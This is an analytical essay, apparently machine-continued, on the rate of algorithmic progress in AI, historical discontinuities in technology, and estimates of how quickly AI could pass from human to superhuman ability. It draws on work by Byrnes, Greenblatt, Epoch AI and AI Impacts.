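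Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to measure the gain from mixture-of-experts models. The gain rose with the share of experts left idle for each token and with the amount of computation. By their fitted formula, each tenfold increase in computation raises the gain by about a quarter, whereas the transformer's gain more than doubles with the same increase.

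"Towards Greater Leverage" predicted a more than sevenfold gain in compute efficiency at 10^22 training operations and checked the prediction with a full-sized training run. A model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token slightly outperformed an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters after both were trained on the same trillion tokens. This is better evidence than an extrapolated curve, though it tests the formula at only one large amount of compute. The more efficient model also needs more memory because it has nearly three times as many parameters to store.

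Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses this result, and another study's estimate of a 20-fold gain at 10^20 operations, to argue that most pretraining progress has depended on scale. The two estimates differ by a large factor, but in both the gain grows with compute. Forethought also cites an exception, a study in which removing poor text from the training data helped at small compute budgets but became harmful at large enough ones.

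### What Byrnes counts as progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to argue that inventiveness has been overrated. He estimates that the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, has improved about tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of perhaps 3 to mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 to five smaller improvements combined, and perhaps 2 to tricks that the experiments left out.

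He counts better data, tuning for particular chips, and new abilities separately. Tuning can save a lot of money, but its gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. He also counts separately the changes that let models handle much longer inputs, which he thinks are very important but can't quantify.

Byrnes thinks some of the fastest published rates lump these categories together. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic improvements were worth about a factor of 4 a year. At that rate, the total gain over seven years would be more than 16,000-fold. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of capacity, and adding more chips reduces this to 40% because of communication delays. If engineers get back to 60%, they might report a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, even though the company has already counted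 the extra chips and its efficiency is only back where it started.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show little more than that his account is possible. The factor for data is plausible, though, because GPT-2 learned from web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational text.

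Byrnes says that he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model, while Amodei has spent years doing so. Byrnes's tenfold estimate also depends on scale. Replacing his factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models with the 7 that Tian and colleagues found would raise it to about 20. That is still far below 16,000, so new ideas about the core algorithm would still explain only a small part of the improvement since 2018, as he argues.

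### Why some recent estimates are much higher

Other researchers have found rates of progress several times higher than Ho and colleagues did. One of the highest estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about the dangers of superintelligence. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on a combined index of benchmarks. For each level of the index, it finds the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them, and draws a line through them. The computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by about 60 on a weighted average of the lines. The author's overall guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

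The Epoch AI article points out that such lines often pass through only a handful of models. At one level of MIRI's index, the line falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. A similar calculation can use just two models, Grok 4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold drop repeated every month for a year, the total reduction would be a factor of 5^12, or over 240 million.

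A deeper problem is that MIRI measures how quickly developers can catch up with an existing result. Catching up is easier than leading, because a small model can learn from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the computation, but the usual accounting leaves out the computation spent on the teacher. MIRI's rate may be the right one for estimating how soon a dangerous ability will require little computation, but it is a much weaker guide to how quickly better algorithms improve the most capable models.

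Epoch AI's article gives a best guess that improvements in all the software involved in training, including data and reinforcement learning, raise efficiency tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times. It also gives a reason to doubt this figure. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, yet the two networks are not very different. The article suggests that the rest of the gain came from better data and from older inventions whose advantage grows with scale, but it expresses doubt that these are enough. Some studies try to exclude models that learned from other models and still find fast progress. Models have also kept improving recently without much growth in training computation, which scale-dependent gains can't explain.

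Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each estimate includes.

| Source | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | About 1.3 | The core learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer or Chinchilla scaling |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Selected changes to pretraining, while budgets grow |
| Ho and colleagues | About 2.7 | All improvements in pretraining, including better data |
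| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | All of training, including data and reinforcement learning |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Catching up with earlier models on benchmarks |

The lower figures are better evidence about network design, and the higher ones about everything developers do. The gap between them suggests that better data and later training stages matter a great deal. Better data fits neither side of the argument about architecture and scale, because it improves a model without changing the network or adding more data or compute.

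### What a future method would inherit

The transformer, the largest improvement in network design, provided most of its benefit only at scale, so the effects of architecture and scale are partly inseparable. According to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, replacing an LSTM with a transformer removes 17% of the reducible loss at 10^16 operations and 42% at 10^22. Increasing compute from the smaller budget to the larger one removes 60% of the reducible loss for an LSTM and 72% for a transformer. Because each change made the other more valuable, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

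This is a problem for forecasts that treat better algorithms as a separate source of growth. The DeepMind report that projected a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute included a factor of 3 for algorithms. If part of that factor came from running old inventions at larger scale, the factor would shrink when spending on compute slowed. That would also limit what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Reinforcement learning may not follow the same pattern. Forethought thinks it probably depends on scale, since a model must succeed at some tasks before training can reward it, but nobody has measured the effect cleanly.

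A new method might look unpromising in its first tests. If the two fitted curves hold at very small scales, the LSTM beats the transformer below about 10^13 operations, so a laboratory that compared them with less compute than that would have kept the wrong one. As compute grows, the advantage of a method with a steeper curve becomes easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had yet discovered the transformer, even a bad version would easily beat an LSTM today, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. Discovering such a method late would therefore bring a bigger jump.

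That gives some support to the idea of a compute overhang, but less to Byrnes's picture of a small group with a few chips. With the compute such a group could use for its early experiments, the transformer was at most tens of times better than its predecessor. Byrnes could reply that his method needn't follow either curve, and these results don't rule that out. But the transformer, the best precedent for a new method, showed most of its advantage only once developers could train it with large amounts of compute.

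## Whether earlier changes of method caused sudden jumps

The transformer's advantage grew over years as developers trained larger models, so it can't show what happens when a new method takes over quickly, but other inventions might. Researchers have searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. Within AI, there are clear records of test scores for two changes of method since 2010: deep learning for images in 2012 and reasoning models in 2024.

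### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by a group that researches the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / earlier progress per year − years since the old record

Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 today would be 100 years of progress at that rate, made in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it exceeds 10 years and large if it exceeds 100. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record obviously departs from it, which is a matter of judgement.

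The size of a jump depends heavily on how one extends the old trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as strong as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as strong. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That jump equals about 3 million years of progress on the old trend if the trend was linear, but about 5,600 years if strength was doubling every 500 years. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates around 7,000 years.

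Whether a new method caused a sudden jump also depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

AI also advances much faster than most technologies in the study, so a jump of the same size equals fewer years of progress at the earlier rate. In a forecast, Greenblatt singles out the possibility of two years' progress at once. Such a jump could matter a great deal, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate one.

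### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts compiled its list of possible jumps from its researchers' knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which it offered a bounty. It then looked for measurements and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, but only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Record | Jump in years |
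|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
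| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends contained such a jump. Since AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to have one, it treats that share as a loose upper limit for technology in general. The average trend had a jump about every thousand years, which would make the chance of a jump over the next 25 years about 2.5%. That figure is probably too low for a modern field, because some of the trends go back to antiquity and most of the jumps came after 1800. On average, 14% of a trend's total progress came in large, robust jumps.

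The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six trends tracked how well a product did its main job, and they had only two jumps in total, neither of them large. A jump in one feature didn't always make a product better at its job. The *Great Eastern* was a giant ship but lost money for years, and the Paris Gun had a very long range but was inaccurate and carried a small shell. General ability in AI is closer to doing the main job than to a single feature, so this is some evidence against a jump in AI.

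Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare. Of the exceptions he lists in *Foom & Doom 1*, only "(arguably) nuclear chain reactions" overlaps with AI Impacts' list. The others, such as wheeled suitcases, show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but such an idea needn't cause a jump when someone finally has it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, agrees that scientists seem not to have realized that nuclear weapons were possible until they were already worth a huge effort to build. But the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, so it is a poor precedent for a small group with a few chips.

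The transatlantic flight is more useful because it shows how steady progress can produce a sudden record. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, which was the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aircraft didn't have the range, and their speeds kept rising while designers worked on that. Sixteen years of improvement in speed therefore entered the record at once in 1919, when a plane first flew the whole way, about four times faster than the best liner.

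Without such a threshold, aircraft would have overtaken ships as soon as they matched their speed, and the record would have started to climb faster without a jump. So whether a new AI method causes a jump may depend on whether something keeps it out of use while it improves.

Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, come closer to a surprise discovery. Physicists thought their standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature. The theory made this surprising, but it was only 26 years ahead of the trend. A related ceramic exceeded 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125. A weaker version came first, which is evidence for Christiano's side of his argument with Yudkowsky, but it came only a year earlier, which is evidence for Yudkowsky's.

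### AlexNet in 2012

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million photographs labelled by people. They could make five guesses for each photograph. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep learning program in 2010 or 2011. The only one entered in 2012, AlexNet, won with an error rate about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. By 2014, nearly all the entries used deep learning.

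AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds only a small jump. AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the trend when measured by the error rate, 4 years by the logarithm of the error rate (which treats each halving as equal progress), and 6 years by the reciprocal of the error rate. The trend is based on only two contests. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports that the categories changed before both the 2011 and 2012 contests, but treats the results as comparable.

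The later contests make AlexNet look less like a jump. The table adds results for 2015 and 2017 from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner's error rate | Average yearly reduction since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 36% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 21% |

AlexNet removed 36% of the remaining errors in a year, and the winners of the next two contests removed errors at the same average rate. So 2012 was the first year of a faster trend, and later teams kept it going with new network designs. If AlexNet had brought a one-off jump, progress would have returned to about 9% a year.

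AlexNet used an old method, the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates LeNet, a pioneering network for classifying images, to 1998. LeCun and two other pioneers of deep learning later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. This supports Byrnes's claim that a field can neglect the method that will replace its own. But it also supports Christiano's view, since weaker versions had existed for 14 years.

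### Reasoning models in 2024

OpenAI's first reasoning models are a better test because there are scores for many models before and after them. Individual benchmarks are of little use because, according to Epoch AI, models usually approach the maximum score within one to three years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a scale that combines nearly 40 benchmarks to compare models that were not tested on the same ones. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

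Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, o1-mini raised it to 136.6 on 12 September 2024 and o1 raised it to 142.7 on 17 December, a gain of 12.7 points in half a year. How large a jump this was depends on the rate of progress used for comparison.

| Comparison | Points per year | Years of progress in the 12.7 points | Jump, after subtracting the half-year |
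|---|---|---|---|
| Records from December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Models without reasoning, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet only | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Records after April 2024 | 15.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The rates in the top and bottom rows come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used an earlier edition of the index. The third row is closest to AI Impacts' method, because it uses only what a forecaster could have known in June 2024. It is also the least reliable, because GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130, so the true rate could be anything from about zero to 7 points a year. A jump of one to two years is a reasonable estimate.

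Most of the later gain came from faster progress after that jump. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting models without reasoning. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. It then rose by about 14 points a year. By June 2026 it was about 18 points above where the old line would have been, and the initial jump accounted for only about a quarter of that gap.

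It is less certain that reasoning caused the whole change. Epoch AI's earlier analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and its range of plausible dates ends in August, still before that model's release. The early date may result from how the analysis fitted the data. It required the old and new trend lines to meet, so it couldn't represent a sudden jump and had to start the faster line earlier. The two lines from the September 2026 data cross in February 2024 if extended backwards, though no reasoning model existed then.

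But progress also sped up among models without reasoning. Their record score rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 11 points a year from then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. These rates are based on few models and uncertain scores, but they suggest that something besides reasoning was also improving.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more computation to answer. No data separate the effects of these changes. The report found a jump and a trend two to three times faster than before on the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted the data well, so there may not have been a sharp break.

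Progress didn't speed up on a fourth measure, WeirdML. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, but it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results to compare with. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, so the jump may have been more in those subjects than in general ability.

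An index built from benchmarks has other weaknesses. *General capability*, an online essay, compares it to IQ, where the difference between 85 and 100 isn't the same amount of intelligence as the difference between 115 and 130. The size of a point depends on assumptions in the statistical model, so a "rate per year" depends on them too. The essay also objects that people choose benchmarks in response to existing models. If reasoning models are good at competition mathematics, for example, researchers will write harder mathematics tests to tell them apart, and an index built from those tests will give extra weight to what the models do best. METR's time horizons use a more natural unit, but they mostly cover programming. Epoch AI found that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, less than half the acceleration in the index.

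### The pattern each view predicts

| Pattern | Past example | Who expects it from the next method |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change | Capacity of transatlantic cables as optical fibre replaced copper | Alexander, who expects progress to continue at the old rate |
| A lasting faster rate | Book production after the printing press, when the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 | Greenblatt thinks this possible. It also fits Christiano's forecast of rapid but continuous growth. |
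| A one-off step | The *Great Eastern*, which on many measures had no larger successor for about forty years | Byrnes, with a step that goes all the way to superintelligence |

Jumps often coincide with a faster rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she warns that this was a quick observation. The new superconductors are an example, since the record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

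Reasoning models are another mixed case. The jump was small, as Christiano and Greenblatt would expect, but the rate of progress doubled, which fits poorly with Alexander's prediction that a new method will continue the old trend. The doubling is also a problem for anyone who forecasts by extending that trend, because it mattered more than the jump.

The step also gave OpenAI only a short lead. In Epoch AI's data, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was within three points of o1 about a month after o1's release, and Google took the record at the end of March 2025. A new method that other companies can copy this quickly won't leave one group far ahead. Byrnes could answer that his method would reach superintelligence before anyone had time to copy it.

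### Methods that owe nothing to human examples

None of this directly tests a method like Byrnes's, which would learn without imitating people. AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labeled, and reasoning models start from a network trained on human text.

Programs that teach themselves board games are a closer match. AI Impacts once listed Go as a particularly important case to check, according to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, but its study measured only two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years. A game with fixed rules would also test only part of Byrnes's claim, because a program can practise it perfectly without understanding anything else.

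The first transatlantic flight is closer to the pattern Byrnes describes. A new technology improved for years without affecting a record, then passed a threshold and broke the record by a wide margin. In his account, the threshold is the ability to do something that language models can't.

But aircraft weren't obscure before 1919. The one that crossed the Atlantic that year was a modified bomber, and several teams were competing for a newspaper's prize. Telegraphs worked on land before anyone laid a cable under the ocean, and Grace thinks people watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles caused. Each of these technologies visibly worked on a smaller scale first. Byrnes's forecast requires a method that has no impressive smaller use, in robotics or anywhere else, until it is nearly finished.

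## How far superhuman ability lies beyond human ability

An AI that has just matched human ability could take from months to many years to become far superhuman, depending on how much work separates the two levels. Forecasters disagreed about this distance long before today's language models existed.

### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein close together a little further to the right, and continues far beyond them. He calls the everyday scale, with the village idiot at the bottom and Einstein at the top, parochial. He thinks the two differ only by "engine tweaks" because they have all the same brain parts, whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a substantially different design. When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist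 Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be way off to the right.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives reasons to doubt both the drawing and the inference some people make from it, that AI will take a long time to reach the village idiot and then overtake Einstein almost at once. The most productive scientists in a laboratory often achieve at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. The fastest runners can run a mile four times as fast as mediocre ones, even though all runners have bodies of nearly the same design.

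AI Impacts also argues that the similarity of human brains is weak evidence of how hard they would be to improve. Each generation adds harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence whether better brains were easy or hard to design. A machine usually gets worse when a random part breaks, but adding a random part doesn't improve it. By the same reasoning, the wide spread in human performance doesn't prove that moving a program across that range takes a lot of work. Programs that have already crossed it are better evidence.

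### Chess and Go

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a win, should be:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. Beginners are rated around 800. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program at that level to 1957, though from a chart with no clear source. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest human rating at the time, Garry Kasparov's 2,851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match nine years earlier, but that win didn't make it the stronger player overall.

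In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimates that AI took over 30 years to cross that range. The table adds cases AI Impacts has collected from other fields.

| Skill | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | Better than a beginner by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 years |
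| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
| *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz | Weaker champions | Above the best champion, 2011 | 2 to 3 years |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The last two cases took much less time, but they cover only part of the human range. Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, so programs gained about 47 points a year above the human range, compared with 43 a year within it.

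The decades that progress took in chess don't imply decades for language models, because computers improved slowly then by today's standards. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists a leading program of 1984, rated 1,631, that ran on a 4 MHz processor. The program that passed human level in 2005 ran on a 1,200 MHz processor, which had 300 times the clock speed and also did more work per cycle. If hardware and investment grew by Genewein and colleagues' yearly factors of 1.5 and 2.5, together they would produce a 300-fold increase in a little over four years. Better programs mattered too. For engines of roughly the past decade, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the gain in Elo to computation and the rest to algorithms.

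Progress in Go was also uneven. Programs took decades to get through the amateur levels. Then, according to Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), they went from never having won a game against a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in six months. The faster progress came partly from a change of method. In a chart accompanying Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), the older program Crazy Stone has a rating of about 1,900 and the first AlphaGo about 3,100.

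### One training run

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, went from random moves to superhuman play in a single training run. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search chose and who won the game. The improved network makes the next round of searches better.

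Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner after 3 hours of training. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. It played using 4 of Google's AI chips, while the older version used 48. A similar program, AlphaZero, learned chess from scratch and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after 4 hours, according to DeepMind (2018).

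AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours leave out the research that made the run possible, whereas the 49 years in chess include the time people spent looking for good methods. Researchers had already developed the search and the deep networks, and two of the changes to the network since the Lee Sedol match each added about 600 Elo points. The 36 hours are more relevant to Byrnes's forecast, because he expects most of the research to come before anybody notices the new method.

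The result also depended on giving the program time to search. After a 40-day run with a larger network, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, slightly below the first AlphaGo. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. A language model therefore probably won't improve as steeply unless it can also benefit from long deliberation.

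Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. In Go, at least, imitating experts limited how strong the program could become.

### What ten times more computation buys

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to put such gains on a common scale. He measures skill in standard deviations, a statistical unit of spread, and assumes that skill within a profession follows a bell curve. The table applies this scale to a profession of 2 million people.

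| Standard deviations above the median | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th |
| 1 | About 300,000th |
| 2 | About 50,000th |
| 3 | 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | The best person in two such professions |
| 6 | The best in 500 |
| 7 | The best in 400,000 |

Greenblatt estimates that once AI can match top professionals and fully automate AI research, a tenfold increase in effective compute would add about 1.2 standard deviations of skill and allow three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. He says the 1.2 sounds more precise than it is, and that he means a bit above 1 "with huge error bars". He bases the estimate on four kinds of evidence.

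First, on exams, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a college admission test, to 1.9 on a calculus exam. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which implies a gain of roughly 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase.

OpenAI's reasoning models give a similar figure. On competition programming and mathematics, o1 was about 1 standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was better than o1 by about the same amount. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the computation of o1, and Greenblatt assumes that the step from o1-preview to o1 was similar. One reader objected that he counts only the computation used for reinforcement learning. If that was a small part of total training, total computation grew much less than tenfold and the return on it was higher. Greenblatt thought this made his estimate only slightly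 too low, because reinforcement learning drove most of the gains on these tasks.

Greenblatt's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase, comes from reading one graph by eye. The program's rating rose from 2,400 to 4,000 between hours 15 and 40 of training. He equates this with going from about the 1,000th-best player in the world to slightly better than the best, a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations. Since 40 hours is about 2.7 times as long as 15, that is a little over 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

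Greenblatt lowers this figure for several reasons. Comparing two moments in one training run can make progress look too fast, and a proper comparison would use separate runs, each with the best network size for the amount of computation used. The later and larger AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more computation to reach the same ratings. He suspects that the original AlphaGo, which was first trained on human games, crossed the human range much more slowly. He also suspects that returns might be closer to 1 without search.

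The fourth comparison uses human brains. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger, or about 12% by volume, has an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 20 such steps, since 1.12^20 is close to 10, and 20 × 0.3 gives 6 standard deviations. Developers would split a tenfold increase in a language model's computation between a larger network and more data, so the network would be about three times larger, which halves the estimate to 3 standard deviations. Greenblatt's full range is 2 to 6 standard deviations.

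This is the weakest of the four because it extends a correlation among brains of similar size to brains ten times larger, and because good genes or youth may make a brain both larger and better. Yet Greenblatt settled on 1.2 partly because of the brain figures, although the evidence from language models suggests about 1. He has also said that returns at today's level of ability are probably lower than 1.2.

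### From returns to years

In his reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt took 2 standard deviations above the median as a skilled human and 7.5 as strongly superhuman, about 3 beyond the best Go player. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues project, then:

years needed = 5.5 / standard deviations gained per tenfold increase

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. Its last column shows how far a system would advance immediately with a new method that was 1,000 times more efficient, which is equivalent to three tenfold increases.

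| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Effective compute needed | Time at tenfold a year | Immediate gain from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exams and reasoning models) | 320,000 times as much | 5.5 years | 3.0 |
| 1.2 (AI near top professionals) | 38,000 times as much | 4.6 years | 3.6 |
| 2 (low estimate for Go) | 560 times as much | 2.8 years | 6.0 |
| 4 (high estimate for Go) | 24 times as much | 1.4 years | 12.0 |

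At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, the new method would lift a skilled system from 2 standard deviations to 5.6, slightly better than the best person in most professions. Reaching 7.5 would take about another year and a half. If language models had already reached 4.5, about the level of the best human Go player, the same method would take them to 8.1. The later a new method arrives, the more likely it is to take AI from human to strongly superhuman ability in one step, even if the method itself is no better.

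The bell curve is an assumption, and Greenblatt also considers a model in which each tenfold increase improves an AI's rank by a factor of 20, such as from 2,000th to 100th. About one person in 44 is 2 standard deviations above the median, and about one in 31 trillion would be 7.5 above it. Moving from the first level to the second takes 9.1 tenfold increases, about twice as many as under the bell curve. He thinks the bell curve predicts progress that is too fast near the top of the human range and the ranking model predicts progress that is too slow beyond it. If the ranking model applies up to the best of 2 million people and the bell curve applies after that, the whole improvement takes about 5.7 years.

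These times also assume that effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. Greenblatt's median guess is that it would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. At a constant pace, that would cut the 4.6 years to about nine months. Takeoff could therefore be fast even without a high return on computation.

### Whether one method's returns apply to another

A gain in efficiency is measured against the old method, so the size of the initial jump in ability depends on the old method's returns. Later progress depends on those of the new method. If the old method could never reach the level the new method reaches, as Byrnes believes of language models, no finite efficiency gain describes the difference.

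Returns to computation probably differ between methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer's reducible loss falls faster with computation than an LSTM's. If skill rose in proportion to the logarithm of the loss, a method with an advantage of that size would turn 1.2 standard deviations into about 1.7. Nobody has shown that skill rises this way, so the calculation shows only that a modest change in a scaling law could make superhuman ability noticeably easier to reach.

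Go is well suited to fast returns because a program can practise it in perfect simulation. A system learning to run a company would get slower and less reliable feedback, and might learn less from the same computation even if its method were better.

The brain comparison suggests faster progress. Greenblatt expects returns to move closer to the brain's as AI becomes quite superhuman. If a brain-like method gained 3 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation, it could climb from 2 to 7.5 standard deviations with 8 to 70 times more computation. That would support Byrnes's expectation that AI will pass through this range quickly, but the estimate extrapolates from small differences in brain size. The evidence is consistent with returns that differ by a factor of six, and little of it comes from methods that learn general skills without imitation.

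### How much spare computation there might be

Forecasters have long used the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. In 1988 Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation it would take to train something like the brain, allowed for better algorithms, and reached a median date of 2050.

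How much computation the brain does is uncertain. A participant in the online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second at its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The participant estimates that these operations would use about 0.1 to 1 watt, and that the brain could therefore hardly be more than ten times as efficient as it is. At the cited rate, the brain would perform 10^23 to 10^24 operations in the thirty years, or about a billion seconds, that a person takes to become an expert. The estimate of 3 × 10^23 by one of Byrnes's readers falls within this range.

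GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, equal to the computation in 20 to 200 such lifetimes. Suppose a new method learned as efficiently as the brain, and one lifetime's computation produced median human ability. The table shows how far above the median the method could get with the computation used to train GPT-4. The last row uses Byrnes's lower guess for training a human-level system.

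| Computation for median human ability | Size of GPT-4's budget in comparison | At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase | At 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 20 times | 1.6 above the median | 5.2 |
| 3 × 10^23 | 67 times | 2.2 | 7.3 |
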